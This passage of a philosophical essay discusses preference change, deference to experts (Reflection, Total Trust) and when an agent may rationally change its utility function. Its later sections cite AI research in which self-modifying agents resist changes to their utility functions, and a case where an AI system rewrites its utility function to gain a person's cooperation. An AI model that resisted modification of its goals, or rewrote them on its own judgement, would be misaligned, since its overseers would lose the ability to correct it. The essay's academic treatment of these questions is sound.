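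Personally transformative experiences are harder to redescribe. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, a blog post that develops her argument, points out that such an experience needn't teach a person anything new. Pettigrew imagines someone who currently values time with friends more than time with family and knows that adopting a child would reverse this. We can fill in some utilities for her:

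| | By her present utilities | By the utilities she would have as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| She adopts | 5 | 10 |
| She doesn't adopt | 8 | 4 |

Suppose she knows all four numbers and what life with a child is like. If she adopts, she will reverse her ranking of the same two lives without learning anything new about either.

The defender can try again by counting the agent's likings at different times as features of the world. Her overall utility function then averages the scores her earlier and later selves give to the life she actually leads, assuming that the scores share a common scale. If she doesn't adopt a child, her values stay the same and both selves give her life 8, so the average is 8. If she adopts, her earlier self gives her life 5 and her later self gives it 10. With equal weights the average is 7.5, so she prefers not to adopt. If she still weights the two selves equally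 once she is a parent, she will still rank not adopting higher overall, so her ultimate preferences will not have changed.

But she may not keep the same weights. If as a parent she gives her earlier outlook a weight of only 0.1, adopting gets 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5, which is more than 8, so her overall ranking of the two lives reverses. Pettigrew describes a similar shift in what he calls second-order utilities, which concern what one values valuing. The woman now values valuing friends above family, but this order will reverse if she adopts. The redescription therefore saves the fixity requirement only if the weights stay fixed, and we have seen no reason why they must.

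The defender might instead say that the parent's change is neither rational nor irrational, because it just happened to her, like going grey. But this would concede that ultimate preferences can change without any lapse in rationality. The defender could then claim only that reason never brings about such a change.

The philosopher Agnes Callard challenges this weaker claim with her account of aspiration, which Ammann (2023) summarises in *1. Premise one*, part of a series of essays on value change. Someone who wants to appreciate haute cuisine may have only a vague idea of what is good about it. Because of that idea, she seeks out meals and pays attention to them, and in time she comes to value the food as other enthusiasts do. Callard regards this as a rational process that produces new values, because the aspirant guided herself to them.

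One could reply that the aspirant had a more fundamental value all along. Ammann considers Garry, who learns to love poetry. Perhaps he always wanted pleasure and has just found another way to get it, much as someone who wants chocolates loses interest in a yellow box on hearing that it is empty. She answers that one can always invent a deeper constant value to explain a change in shallower ones. The assumption that Garry seeks pleasure is consistent with him coming to love jazz or never liking it, so it predicts nothing.

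This doesn't prove that Garry had no such deeper value, but we can look at which lives he would choose. Suppose that before he took up poetry, he would have been indifferent between a life with poetry and an equally pleasant life with television. If he would now accept a less pleasant life to keep the poetry, he doesn't value it only for its pleasure, and his ultimate preferences have changed.

### Meeting things one has never valued

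People also have to evaluate things they had never thought about, and Ammann argues that this alone forces their values to change. Nobody is born knowing all the ways the world could be, so people sometimes meet situations towards which they have no evaluative attitude. To cope, they must form one, and on her view forming it is a change in values. She mentions reliable contraception, which raised new questions about sex, marriage and women's rights, and artificial wombs, which may one day raise others about parenthood.

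Ammann uses "value change" more broadly than decision theorists do. It covers replacing a value, adding a new one, and making an existing one more precise. For example, Clara used to think that honesty meant not knowingly saying false things, and later decided that it also ruled out deceiving people without saying anything false. Ammann counts this as a value change only if Clara could have developed her idea of honesty differently, say by coming to accept white lies. Otherwise she would only have been working out a value she already had.

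A defender may say that values always unfold in this way, and that an adult's response to artificial wombs was latent in her from childhood. Ammann describes a child who hates all violence. The child might grow up to be a pacifist, or might decide that a state with a monopoly on force is the best way to keep violence down. If the outcome depends on the child's experiences, then the early aversion didn't settle it. If it was settled by something hidden in the child, we can't find out what that was until the child grows up, so positing it doesn't help us predict or explain anything. Ammann also thinks it very unlikely that a mind with limited resources could already represent everything it will ever come to value.

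I find it more promising for the defender to separate filling a gap from changing one's mind.

If someone has no preference between two possibilities because she has never thought of one of them, then forming a preference doesn't reverse anything. Strohmaier and Messerli, in their 2023 book *Preference Change*, do count it as preference change when someone ranks options she hadn't compared, such as the films on a streaming service. But a defender of fixed ultimate preferences can let a person fill gaps as she likes, provided that she never reverses a settled preference between worlds. This concedes part of Ammann's point, since a rational person may now form new ultimate preferences that no evidence dictated. It also leaves open how new distinctions should fit with her earlier, coarser valuations.

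Another defence treats expected utility theory as an ideal. In the dialogue *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’*, Ammann's partner compares it to the standard theory of belief, which assumes that agents see every logical consequence of what they believe. Nobody does, but we can still try to approach that standard. Ammann replies that agents normally meet new kinds of things throughout their lives, and that a theory of agents should treat this as normal. She grants that some agents may reach a picture of the world that serves them until they die, and that how often the rest of us have to revise ours is an empirical question.

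Her argument is stronger against fixity as advice for people than as a claim about ideal agents. An agent who had already evaluated every possible world would never need to evaluate a new one, so the rest of us can't learn how to do that from such an agent. Lenman goes further and says human beings have no ultimate preferences, because complete worlds are too large and complex for anyone to think about individually, apart from the actual world and a few very simple imaginary ones. But if he is right, people can't violate the fixity requirement, since they have no ultimate preferences to change.

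### Modelling change without new information

Formal models can represent preference changes that don't come from learning. Strohmaier and Messerli, who think that fundamental preferences sometimes change, distinguish models that include the source of a change from models that only constrain the change. Transitivity is one such constraint. Suppose Lane prefers David Bowie to Britney Spears and Britney Spears to the Bee Gees. If she comes to prefer the Bee Gees to Bowie, she must change at least one of her other two preferences, or her preferences will be circular. But transitivity doesn't determine whether she should come to prefer the Bee Gees to Bowie in the first place.

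Other accounts derive preferences from the reasons that motivate a person. Suppose a philosopher chose her career because it is intellectual, and has stopped caring about that. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest that she should perhaps now prefer carpentry, but probably not mathematical logic, since its appeal is also intellectual. Such an account can explain why several preferences change together. But a defender of fixity will ask whether it was rational for her to stop caring about intellectual work.

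Spohn is more critical of the existing models in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*. He calls a preference change extrinsic if it results from a change in belief and intrinsic if it doesn't. He says most philosophers think that intrinsic changes are neither rational nor irrational, or that we can judge them only morally. He disagrees, but his paper is about how someone should act when she foresees that her preferences may change.

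The models Spohn criticises represent a single decision by an agent's options, credences and utilities. To represent change, they arrange many such decisions in a tree that branches at choices and chance events, and they let the credences and utilities at each point differ in any way from earlier ones. A rule then picks a choice. One rule is to predict what one's later selves will do and choose accordingly, as Ines did when she refused the broker's first trade. Another is to settle on a plan now and hold one's later selves to it. He thinks that each rule is sometimes reasonable, and that the tree doesn't contain the information needed to tell when.

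He argues for this with pairs of stories that have the same decision tree but seem to call for different choices. In one pair, a patient has an even chance of having a disease. Treatment is worth 2 if she has it and −2 if she doesn't, and no treatment is worth −10 if she has it and 2 if she doesn't. A test has a 25% chance of proving that she has the disease, a 25% chance of proving that she doesn't, and a 50% chance of showing nothing. Without the test, she should have the treatment, which has an expected utility of 0. With the test, her expected utility rises to 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, so she should take the test.

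In the companion story, a traveller knows that his train leaves at either 8 or 11. Going early or late has the same utilities as having or refusing the treatment. If he doesn't write the times down, by morning he has a 25% chance of being convinced it leaves at 8, a 25% chance of being convinced it leaves at 11, and a 50% chance of remembering both times. Spohn says that the decision tree is the same, but that the traveller should obviously write the times down.

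A defender of the models has a good answer to this pair, which is that the models treat the two stories differently once we give the traveller the credences that a forgetful person should have. The patient expects whatever the test makes her certain of to be true. Spohn gives the traveller matching credences, which means that the traveller forgets only the wrong time. A traveller who thought he was just as likely to forget the right one would expect forgetting to harm him. He would have a 25% chance of going late with only an even chance of catching his train, so his expected utility would be 0.25 × (−4) = −1, compared with 0 if he wrote the times down.

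Spohn's other pair of stories is about intrinsic change, and this answer doesn't work there. In one, a beautiful brochure has made him want a €3,000 holiday, and he can either commit himself to booking it in the morning or sleep on it. In the other, he is about to pass hawkers selling souvenirs he considers junk, and he can either ignore them or listen and risk being talked into buying something. In each case, the option he now prefers is worth 1 to him and the other 0, and keeping an open mind gives him an even chance of reversing his preference. By his present utilities, sticking to his preference is worth 1 and keeping an open mind is worth 0.5, so he should close his mind both times. Yet he finds it reasonable to sleep on the holiday and to ignore the hawkers, though he doesn't think either case has an objectively correct answer.

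The defender could say that the agent really wants to go on the holiday if his excitement lasts, so the numbers given for his present utilities are wrong. Spohn admits that a finer description might separate his pairs, but expects that someone could then construct new pairs with the same problem. The defender's description also does not explain why the agent wants his excitement to last. Presumably he suspects that the brochure has put him in a poor state to judge holidays, and Spohn thinks the models leave out this suspicion.

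Spohn proposes that decision models should record whether a change puts the agent in a better or worse position to decide, by her own judgement when she considers the possible developments. Learning something improves her position, while forgetting or emotional turmoil usually makes it worse. People can reasonably differ about this, since one person may trust only her sober moods while another may have learned to listen to her rare excitements. Spohn leaves others to work out how a model could include such judgements and how a decision rule could use them.

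### Telling reasonable changes from unreasonable ones

Anyone who rejects the fixity requirement but doesn't think every change is reasonable needs something like Spohn's distinction. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Arneson, in which someone devoted to a spouse, friends, philosophy and mountain biking can take a pill that instantly removes these desires and leaves only a desire to know more about the world. Most people would regard this change very differently from the one that comes with having a child.

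The difference is surprisingly hard to explain. Neither the pill's user nor the woman who adopted gained new information. She will be glad afterwards that she adopted, and the pill's user will be just as glad to be free to learn. Both changes look bad by the utilities each person has beforehand. Speed doesn't distinguish the cases either, because a drug could take years to work and a parent can come to love a child in an afternoon.

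People already make such distinctions about their own futures. In one case from *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, you love Disney's water parks and could pay £100 to join a 20-year waiting list for a new one, but you know that you will have lost interest by then. In another, you favour a liberal immigration policy but expect to become illiberal over the next 20 years, and you can choose now which policy your country will have then. It seems sensible to stay off the waiting list and to choose the liberal policy. You defer to your later self about the water park because you think either attitude to it is permissible, but not about immigration, because you think your later values will be wrong.

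Deference would make this sort of judgement the criterion, so that a change is rational if the agent, by her present utilities, would rather decide with the new ones. Someone who trusts her future self's taste in holidays might meet this condition, while someone who dreads what a pill would make her want would not. But as we saw with Omohundro's book lover, an agent ordinarily can't gain, by her present utilities, from deciding with different ones. A defender of the proposal therefore has to explain how an agent could ever prefer to do so.

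## How deference works for beliefs

It is easier to see why someone would want to use another person's credences for her decisions. When the cook told Ines that the fish was bad, she asked for the bread, because the cook had seen the refrigerator and she hadn't. If she'd had to order before hearing this, she might have let the cook order for her, but that would have made sense only if the cook wanted for her what she wanted for herself. The theory of deference for beliefs assumes that the expert and the person who defers have the same utilities and differ only in their credences. Deferring to experts with different utilities raises further problems.

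*Deference Done Right* uses "expert" broadly, to include highly rational people, objective chances and one's own future credences. It examines exactly what deferring to an expert requires of a person's own credences.

### Copying the expert

The simplest answer is that she should copy them. This is Reflection:

π(H | P = ρ) = ρ(H)

Here π is the agent's credence function, P is the expert's, whatever it turns out to be, and ρ is a particular one the expert might have. If Ines reflects a weather forecaster and learns that the forecaster's credence in rain is 0.7, her credence in rain becomes 0.7.

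An agent who reflects an expert will gladly delegate to her. Conditional on the expert having certain credences, the agent has the same ones, so she rates every option as the expert does and considers the expert's choice best. If the agent instead chooses without hearing from the expert, she has to make the same choice whatever the expert thinks.

But Reflection fails for modest experts, who aren't certain that their own opinions are the ones that deserve deference. In *Evidence*, Dorst imagines that you and Imani share the same evidence and know each other's opinions. One of you has judged the evidence correctly and is therefore the expert. Imani is certain that she is the expert, while you think it is equally likely to be either of you. Suppose you learn that the expert is 0.5 confident that Imani is the expert. Reflection requires you to be 0.5 confident too. But Imani's confidence is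 1, so you must be the expert, and your credence that she is should drop to 0.

The same thing happens with any modest expert. Say someone who may be the expert is only 0.7 confident that she is. If you suppose that she is the expert, you must be certain that she is, but Reflection would make you only 0.7 confident. This happens because learning what the expert thinks can give you information she lacked when she formed her opinion.

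Dorst argues that people often ought to have such doubts, in reply to the objection that a real expert would have none. For example, you and your colleague Disa are looking at two spoons. You are fairly confident that the top one is longer, but you discover that Disa, who has the same evidence, is less confident. Most people think this should lower your confidence at least a little. But if you were certain that the evidence supported your original opinion, you could conclude that Disa had misjudged it and ignore her. So if you should take her disagreement seriously, you should already have had some doubt about what the evidence supported.

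### The expert who is always on the wrong side

Several philosophers have proposed a repair, New Reflection:

π(H | P = ρ) = ρ(H | P = ρ)

On this principle, the agent adopts the credences that the expert would have if she also learned who the expert is. This gives the right answer in the first example. When you learn that the expert is 0.5 confident in Imani, you learn that you are the expert, and an expert who learned this would give Imani a credence of 0. For an expert without self-doubt, the two principles give the same credences, because she is already certain that she is the expert.

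In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) object that someone can satisfy New Reflection while regarding the expert as an anti-expert. Suppose a coin has landed and you are 0.5 confident of heads. If it landed heads, the expert is 0.8 confident of tails, and if it landed tails, she is 0.8 confident of heads. Learning that the expert favours tails would make you certain of heads. An expert who favours tails would also become certain of heads if she learned that her credences were the expert's, so you satisfy New Reflection. But if you are offered a bet on either heads or tails, paying +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the expert is sure to choose the losing bet. Letting her choose is worth −1 to you, and choosing either bet yourself is worth 0.

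Deferring to someone involves more than finding her opinions informative. New Reflection gives you the right advice about what to conclude from the expert's opinion: if she favours tails, you should bet on heads. You could learn in the same way from a compass that always points south, but you wouldn't be deferring to it.

### Letting the expert decide

Dorst and colleagues therefore define deference as practical deference on every decision, which they compare to giving the expert power of attorney. More exactly, for every decision problem and every option O in it:

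EU(letting the expert choose) ≥ EU(O)

The agent calculates both sides using her own credences. For each world, she considers which option the expert would choose there and how well it would turn out, then averages the results. She has to do this before learning what the expert thinks.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* gives a small example. There are two possible states, a and b, and a principal, who is deciding whether to delegate, gives each a credence of 0.5. She can bet on either state, for a payoff of +1 if she is right and −1 if she is wrong. The expert's credences depend on which state is actual:

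| | If a is actual | If b is actual |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's credence in a | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Expert's estimate of betting on a | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Expert's estimate of betting on b | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| Expert's choice | bet on a | bet on b |
| Payoff | +1 | +1 |

Each bet is worth 0 to the principal if she chooses for herself, but delegating is worth 1 because she knows that the expert leans towards the truth in both states. The expert is less optimistic and values its own choice at only 0.6 or 0.8. The principal defers to this modest expert without satisfying Reflection, since if she learned that the expert's credence in a was 0.8, she would be certain of a.

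For other bets, the expert's caution may mean missing a gain. Suppose the choice is whether to accept a bet that pays 1 in state a and loses 5 in state b. Even in state a, the expert estimates the bet at 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 and refuses it. But the principal would have refused it too, since she estimates it at −2. She therefore loses nothing by delegating, which is all the definition requires.

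### Total Trust

Checking every possible decision problem would be endless, so it helps to have a condition on the credences themselves. Dorst and colleagues call theirs Total Trust:

E(X | the expert's estimate of X ≥ t) ≥ t

X can be any quantity with a value in each world, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the payoff of a bet, and t can be any number. E is the agent's own estimate, or expectation. If she learns that the expert's estimate of X is at least 6, her own must be at least 6, but it can be higher.

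Modest experts can satisfy this condition because "at least" allows for their self-doubt. You and Imani are both at least 0.5 confident that Imani is the expert, so learning that the expert is too doesn't change your credence of 0.5. Learning that the expert's credence was exactly 0.5 lowered yours to 0 because it ruled out Imani as the expert. The anti-expert violates Total Trust because if you learned that she was at least 0.8 confident of heads, your own credence in heads would fall to 0.

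In the two-state example, we can check Total Trust for every quantity X at once. If the expert's estimate of X is at least t in both states, so is the principal's, because her credence of 0.5 in a lies between the expert's two possible credences, 0.8 and 0.1. If the expert's estimate is at least t only in a, then X must be higher in a than in b, because the expert is more confident of a when a is actual. On learning that the expert's estimate is at least t, the principal would know that a is actual. The value of X in a is at least as high as the expert's estimate there, so her own estimate would also be at least t. The same reasoning applies if the expert's estimate is at least t only in b.

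Dorst and colleagues prove that an agent totally trusts an expert if and only if she is willing to delegate every decision problem to the expert.

One direction is fairly easy to prove. Suppose Total Trust fails because, on learning that the expert estimated a gamble at 6 or more, Ines would estimate it at only 4. Ines can choose between the gamble and a sure payoff of 5, or let the expert choose for her. If the expert's estimate can't fall between 5 and 6, the expert will choose the gamble exactly when that estimate is 6 or more. (If it could be 5.5, we could offer a sure 5.8 instead.) Ines expects to get only 4 in those cases, so she would rather take the sure payoff than delegate.

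For the other direction, suppose Ines thinks that some option would do better than letting the expert choose. An option's gain is how much better it would do than whatever the expert will choose. If the expert were certain to estimate this option's gain at zero or less, Total Trust would fail immediately, because Ines estimates it at more than zero. So for Total Trust to hold, there must be worlds in which the expert expects a gain from settling on this option in advance. This can happen only if the expert is modest, and so unsure what she herself will choose.

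Let t be the largest gain that the expert expects from any option in any world. In each world where she expects a gain of t from that option, she would choose it, because otherwise she would expect an even larger gain from the option she preferred. (The full proof deals with ties.) But settling in advance on an option she would choose anyway gains nothing. Ines knows this, so she will expect a gain of 0 from that option when she learns that the expert expects at least t, and Total Trust fails again.

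It matters that X can be any quantity. In *Evidence*, Dorst had proposed a weaker condition, on which you should be confident of a claim when the expert is, including on the supposition that some other claim is true. He conjectured that it was equivalent to delegating every decision. Dorst and colleagues found a counterexample:

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Estimate of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
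| Payoff of the bet | 29 | −3 | −13 | |
| Agent's credences | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
| Expert's credences if world 1 is actual | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.9 |
| Expert's credences if world 2 is actual | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Expert's credences if world 3 is actual | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

The agent satisfies the weaker condition for every claim about which world is actual. But the agent would rather refuse the bet, even though the expert would accept it in all three worlds.

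This theorem covers only cases with finitely many worlds. *Deference and Infinite Frames* (Weatherson 2026) shows that the theorem and two other results about deference do not hold in general when there are infinitely many worlds.

### Accuracy

An agent can be expected to delegate to an expert because she thinks the expert's credences are more accurate, but only if "more accurate" means doing better by every reasonable measure. Suppose Ines is 0.2 confident that there will be a train strike. If there will be one, the expert is already certain of it. If there won't, the expert is 0.4 confident that there will. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared difference between a credence and the truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Ines expects the expert to score 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.128 and herself to score 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Lower is better, so she expects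 the expert to be more accurate by this measure.

Now suppose a bet wins 7 if there is a strike and loses 3 if there isn't. The expert will accept it whatever happens, because its expected value is 1 even at a credence of 0.4. Ines estimates its expected value at −1, so she won't delegate the decision.

Dorst and colleagues use an example of this form to argue that a single measure of accuracy isn't enough. They consider the measures on which anyone expects her own estimate to do better than any other particular number. They prove that an agent totally trusts the expert's estimate of a quantity if and only if she expects it to be at least as accurate as her own by every such measure. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) notes that this result covers one quantity at a time, so extending it to trust in general requires a suitable way to score all of a person's estimates together.

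### Deferring without copying

Most expertise is limited to certain questions. Ines might let a forecaster decide whether she should take an umbrella, but not whether she should change jobs. Dorst and colleagues call this local deference. It can differ from Reflection even when the expert has no self-doubt.

Suppose Alice forecasts rain with a confidence of 100%, 75%, 25% or 0%, and Ines expects the following record over 200 days:

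| Alice's forecast | Days | Days with rain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 75% | 50 | 35 |
| 25% | 100 | 35 |
| 0% | 40 | 0 |

Before hearing a forecast, Ines's credence in rain is 80/200, or 0.4. If she learns only that Alice is at least 75% confident, she raises it to 45/60, or 0.75. But if she learns that Alice is exactly 75% confident, she raises it only to 35/50, or 0.7. She thinks Alice is overconfident at 75%, so she doesn't reflect Alice.

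Ines should still let Alice decide about bets on rain. A bet that wins $27 if it rains and loses $73 if it doesn't is worth accepting if the probability of rain is above 0.73. If Ines decided for herself, she would refuse it every day. Alice would accept it on the 60 days when she is at least 75% confident of rain, winning 45 times and losing 15 times, for a total gain of $120.

The same is true at other odds. A bet on rain is worth accepting only if the probability of rain is above some threshold, which depends on the odds. If the threshold is between 0.25 and 0.75, Alice accepts the bet on days that are rainy 75% of the time and refuses it on days that are rainy 25% of the time. If the threshold is higher, she accepts only on the 10 days when rain is certain. If it is lower, she refuses only on the 40 days when dry weather is certain. Ines can't expect to do better by always accepting or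 always refusing.

Ines would do better still if she could hear the forecast and then decide for herself. She would accept the $27 bet only on the 10 days when Alice was certain of rain, for a total gain of $270. Alice's credences are better for making decisions than Ines's initial ones, but Ines's credences after hearing the forecast would be better than both. If Ines reflected Alice, she would simply adopt Alice's credences after hearing the forecast.

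An expert's credences can be even further off. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* describes an agent whose credence in rain will be either 0.6 or 0.4. If the principal learned that it was 0.6, she would be certain of rain, and if she learned that it was 0.4, she would be certain of dry weather. She should delegate any bet on rain to the agent, even though they would disagree about some bets if she knew its credence. For example, if she learned that it was 0.6, she would gladly pay 90 cents for a bet that returned a dollar if it rained, but the agent would refuse.

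Whether Ines can trust Alice without copying her forecasts depends on which bets are available. Suppose the $27 bet is called off unless Alice's forecast is exactly 75%. Alice would accept it on all 50 of those days, win 35 times and lose 15, and end up $150 poorer. Ines wouldn't let Alice decide on that bet, because it depends on what Alice thinks as well as on the weather. If an expert has no self-doubt and the agent would let her decide everything, including bets like this one, the agent has to reflect her.

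So the claim that practical and theoretical deference coincide for credences needs qualification. If theoretical deference means copying, the two coincide for experts without self-doubt when the agent would delegate every decision. For modest experts, willingness to delegate every decision requires only Total Trust. For decisions about a limited question, Dorst and colleagues show that delegation requires Total Trust about that question, and conjecture that Total Trust is also enough. In each of these cases, learning the expert's opinion still changes what the agent believes. Ines, for example, raises her credence from 0.4 to 0.7, even though she doesn't adopt Alice's 75%.

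### Deferring to one's better-informed self

An expert can also be one's later self. Before Ines lifted the lid of the stew, she could have compared ordering straight away, which was worth 11 to her, with smelling it first. An odd smell would make her order the bread instead, so smelling first was worth 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 12.56, or about 12.

The statistician I. J. Good published a general argument for this in 1967. If E ranges over the things an agent might learn, then

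Σ π(E) × max EU(option | E) ≥ max EU(option)

The left side is the value of learning first and then choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. After learning something, the agent can still choose whatever she would have chosen without it, so choosing the best option given what she learns can't have lower expected utility than choosing now. Its expected utility is higher unless a single option is best whatever she learns. She may still be unlucky and end up worse off because what she learns is misleading.

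The argument has to assume that information is free in a fairly strong sense, so that getting it doesn't change what the options are like. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone who would rather read a crime novel than a biography because she enjoys the suspense. Finding out who the villain is would cost her no money, but it would spoil the novel and leave her with the biography.

In another of the post's cases, a reliable predictor has filled two boxes. If she predicted that you would look out of the window to see whether it was raining, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she predicted that you wouldn't, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. You think each prediction is equally likely. Without looking, you would take the white box, worth $1 on average. Looking would make you confident that she had predicted it, so you would take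 the black box, which by your present credences is worth only 50 cents on average. The post assumes causal decision theory, on which you should evaluate looking by what it would cause, and looking can't change what is already in the boxes. Looking leads you to the wrong box because the act itself is evidence about the prediction, whatever the weather.

Good also assumes that the agent is certain she will update her credences properly. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that people shouldn't be certain of this, since they know about their own biases and could have a stroke. Suppose someone will flip a fair coin twice, and Ann can bet on the second flip, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or not bet at all. She values money in proportion to its amount. If she chooses now, she won't bet. But she thinks there is some probability ε that seeing the first flip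 would make her commit the gambler's fallacy. For example, after heads, she would become 0.9 confident of tails. She would then make a bet that is worth −$0.50 by her present credences. Seeing the first flip is therefore worth −ε/2, and she should refuse to look.

We can describe Ann's problem as a lack of trust in her later self. Her present credence in tails, given that she will become 0.9 confident of tails, is still only 0.5, which violates Total Trust.

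The first flip was useless to Ann anyway, but Neth shows that she may have to refuse useful information too. Suppose the coin has an unknown bias, so that after seeing heads she should be 2/3 confident that the second flip will also land heads. At that credence, a small bet that wins or loses $1 is worth $1/3 to her, and a large bet that wins $2 or loses $10 is worth −$2. With probability ε, she will become overconfident and make the large bet. (Neth imagines her credence rising to 0.9, but the two bets tie there, so it has to be slightly higher.) Seeing the first flip is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative if ε is more than 1/7.

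At lower values of ε, Ann should look in this case, but in other cases she shouldn't. Neth proves that if an agent gives any positive probability to updating other than by conditionalization, there is some decision for which she should refuse free information. The proof uses a bet that she would refuse if she conditionalized but accept if she didn't. Neth assumes that her mistakes would carry no further information about which option is best. Otherwise a failure to conditionalize might help her, as it would if she were clairvoyant.

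Neth argues that Ann can be rational now and still doubt that she will be rational later, even if she always conditionalizes perfectly. Similarly, a teacher may be sensible to grade papers without seeing the students' names if she suspects that knowing a student's previous grade would influence her more than it should.

Dorst and colleagues connect this kind of trust with the older arguments about bookmakers. Suppose a bookmaker offers an agent one set of options before her credences change and another afterwards, and she is free to decline both times. Some bookmaker can guarantee that she loses overall if and only if she would not let her later credences make every decision. David Lewis's argument for conditionalization used a guaranteed loss of this kind, and the result extends it to later selves who doubt their own judgement.

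Good's and Neth's arguments both assume that the agent's utilities stay the same while she learns. Neth explicitly sets aside transformative experiences, which might change them. If Ines expected an evening of conversation to teach her about her friends and also to change how much she valued their company, she could trust her later credences completely and still not want her later self to choose her suppers.

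## What it takes to prefer deciding by another utility function

Ines expects that by spring she will like eating alone. She can ask about her spring tastes what she might have asked about the cook's credences, which is whether things would go better, as she now judges them, if those tastes settled her choices. On the deference proposal, a change from a utility function u to another function v is rational when the answer is yes. More exactly, for every decision problem in some stated range and every option O in it,

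E[u(the option v selects)] ≥ E[u(O)]

E is the agent's expectation, using her present credences, and "the option v selects" is whatever someone maximising expected v would choose. If the inequality holds, she loses nothing by using v to decide. If using v also leads, for some problem, to something better than she could have picked herself, she would rather use v, and v is her practically preferred utility function over that range.

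The inequality is Dorst and colleagues' condition for deference, except that the expert may now have different utilities as well as credences. Their account covers only opinions, so applying it to utilities is an extension. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) hold a similar view in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, where they say that a rational AI system should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to leave it better off by its current utility function. But they are discussing when to bring about a change, and they count all its effects. The proposal counts only how well v would choose, and uses that to test whether the change is reasonable.

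*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes a similar idea from psychology, a 2019 model in which people choose the preferences they expect to maximise their utility, within limits set by how open-minded they are. The model is meant to describe people, and it's unclear what it implies about how they should decide.

### Judging by the old utilities or the new

The test could have judged the change by v, the new utility function, instead of u, the old one. The forum post *Is it rational to modify one's utility function* asks which function is the right one to use, since a change that looks bad by u may offer much higher utility by v.

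Comparing the two totals makes little sense, though, because each function's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Even if the two functions shared a scale, the best function to adopt by this test would be one that gives every world the top score.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) calls agents hedonistic if they judge the future by the utility functions they will have then. It contrasts them with two kinds of agent that judge the future by their present utility functions. An ignorant agent assumes that modifying itself won't change how it chooses, so it is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself. A realistic agent predicts that its later choices will follow from whatever utility function it has by then, so it resists modification. The proposal is for Ines to reason like the realistic agent.

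### When the new utilities are known

First, assume that Ines knows exactly what v is, that someone deciding by v would have the same credences as she has, and that v would affect the world only through the choices it led to. As with Omohundro's book lover, she then can't gain by u from having the decision made by v, because she could have chosen the same option herself. She avoids a loss only if deciding by v always leads to an option that is also best by u. Hibbard (2011) similarly argues in *Model-based Utility Functions* that, under some usual assumptions, artificial agents won't choose to modify their utility functions even if they can.

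So if the proposal requires Ines to strictly prefer deciding by v, no change of utility function meets that requirement. She may still be indifferent between deciding by u and deciding by v, depending on which decisions she will face. If she will only ever choose between outcomes that are certain, v does as well as u as long as it ranks them in the same order. If she will also choose between gambles, ranking the outcomes in the same order is not enough.

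Suppose the possible outcomes for Ines are a week by the sea, a weekend at the lake and staying at home. Her present utility function u assigns them 1, 0.6 and 0, and another function v assigns them 1, 0.3 and 0, so both rank the outcomes in the same order. She can choose either the lake or a coin toss between the sea and home. The lake is worth 0.6 by u and the toss 0.5, so she would take the lake. But the lake is worth 0.3 by v and the toss is still worth 0.5, so if she decides by v she takes the toss and loses 0.1 as measured by u.

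The loss depends on the odds:

| Chance of the sea, otherwise home | Choice by u | Choice by v | Loss by u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | lake | lake | 0 |
| 0.35 | lake | gamble | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | lake | gamble | 0.1 |
| 0.55 | lake | gamble | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | gamble | gamble | 0 |

If every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely to come up, deciding by u gives Ines 0.68 on average and deciding by v gives 0.635.

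The same reasoning shows which functions would do as well as u on every gamble. Let x be the best outcome by u and z the worst. For a function v to do as well, v must also rank x above z, since otherwise deciding by v could lead her to take z when she could have had x. We can then set the zero point and unit of each function so that x has a value of 1 and z has a value of 0, without changing any choices.

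Suppose u places an outcome y strictly between x and z, and the two functions give y different values. If v places y outside the range from 0 to 1, Ines can expose the difference by offering y against x or z directly. Otherwise, she can offer y against a gamble that gives x with probability p and z the rest of the time, where p lies between the two functions' values for y. One function ranks y higher and the other ranks the gamble higher, so choosing by v means taking the option that u ranks lower. Choosing by v avoids every such loss only if the two functions agree about y. (Outcomes that tie with x or z need a slightly different gamble.) Since this holds for every outcome, v is u with a different zero point and unit.

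*L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* explains the general result behind this. If an agent's preferences over a rich enough set of acts satisfy the axioms, those preferences fix her credences exactly and her utilities up to rescaling. Some decision theorists think credences and utilities are nothing more than the preferences they represent. On their view, a utility function that always led to the same choices as u would be u.

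Under these assumptions, the only utility functions that satisfy the proposal for every gamble are rescalings of u. Rescaling doesn't change an agent's values, so the proposal permits nothing that a defender of fixity would forbid. To permit more, we have to drop one of the assumptions.

### When other people respond to the change

Miller and colleagues drop the assumption that v matters only through its choices. In one of their cases, an AI system needs a person's help and promises her a reward. To illustrate with numbers, suppose the help is worth 10 to the system and giving the reward lowers its utility by 4. Once it has the help, the system gets 10 if it keeps the reward and 6 if it hands it over, so it does better by keeping it. The person foresees this and refuses to help, so the system gets 0.

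Now suppose the system visibly changes its utility function to subtract 5 for any broken promise. Once the person has helped, paying the reward is worth 6 by the new function and keeping it is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so the system will pay. The person sees this and helps. The system ends up with 6 instead of 0 by its old function, so the change was worth making. Miller and colleagues emphasise that this works only if others can at least partly observe the function, and that a system powerful enough not to care how others treat it would have no such reason to change.

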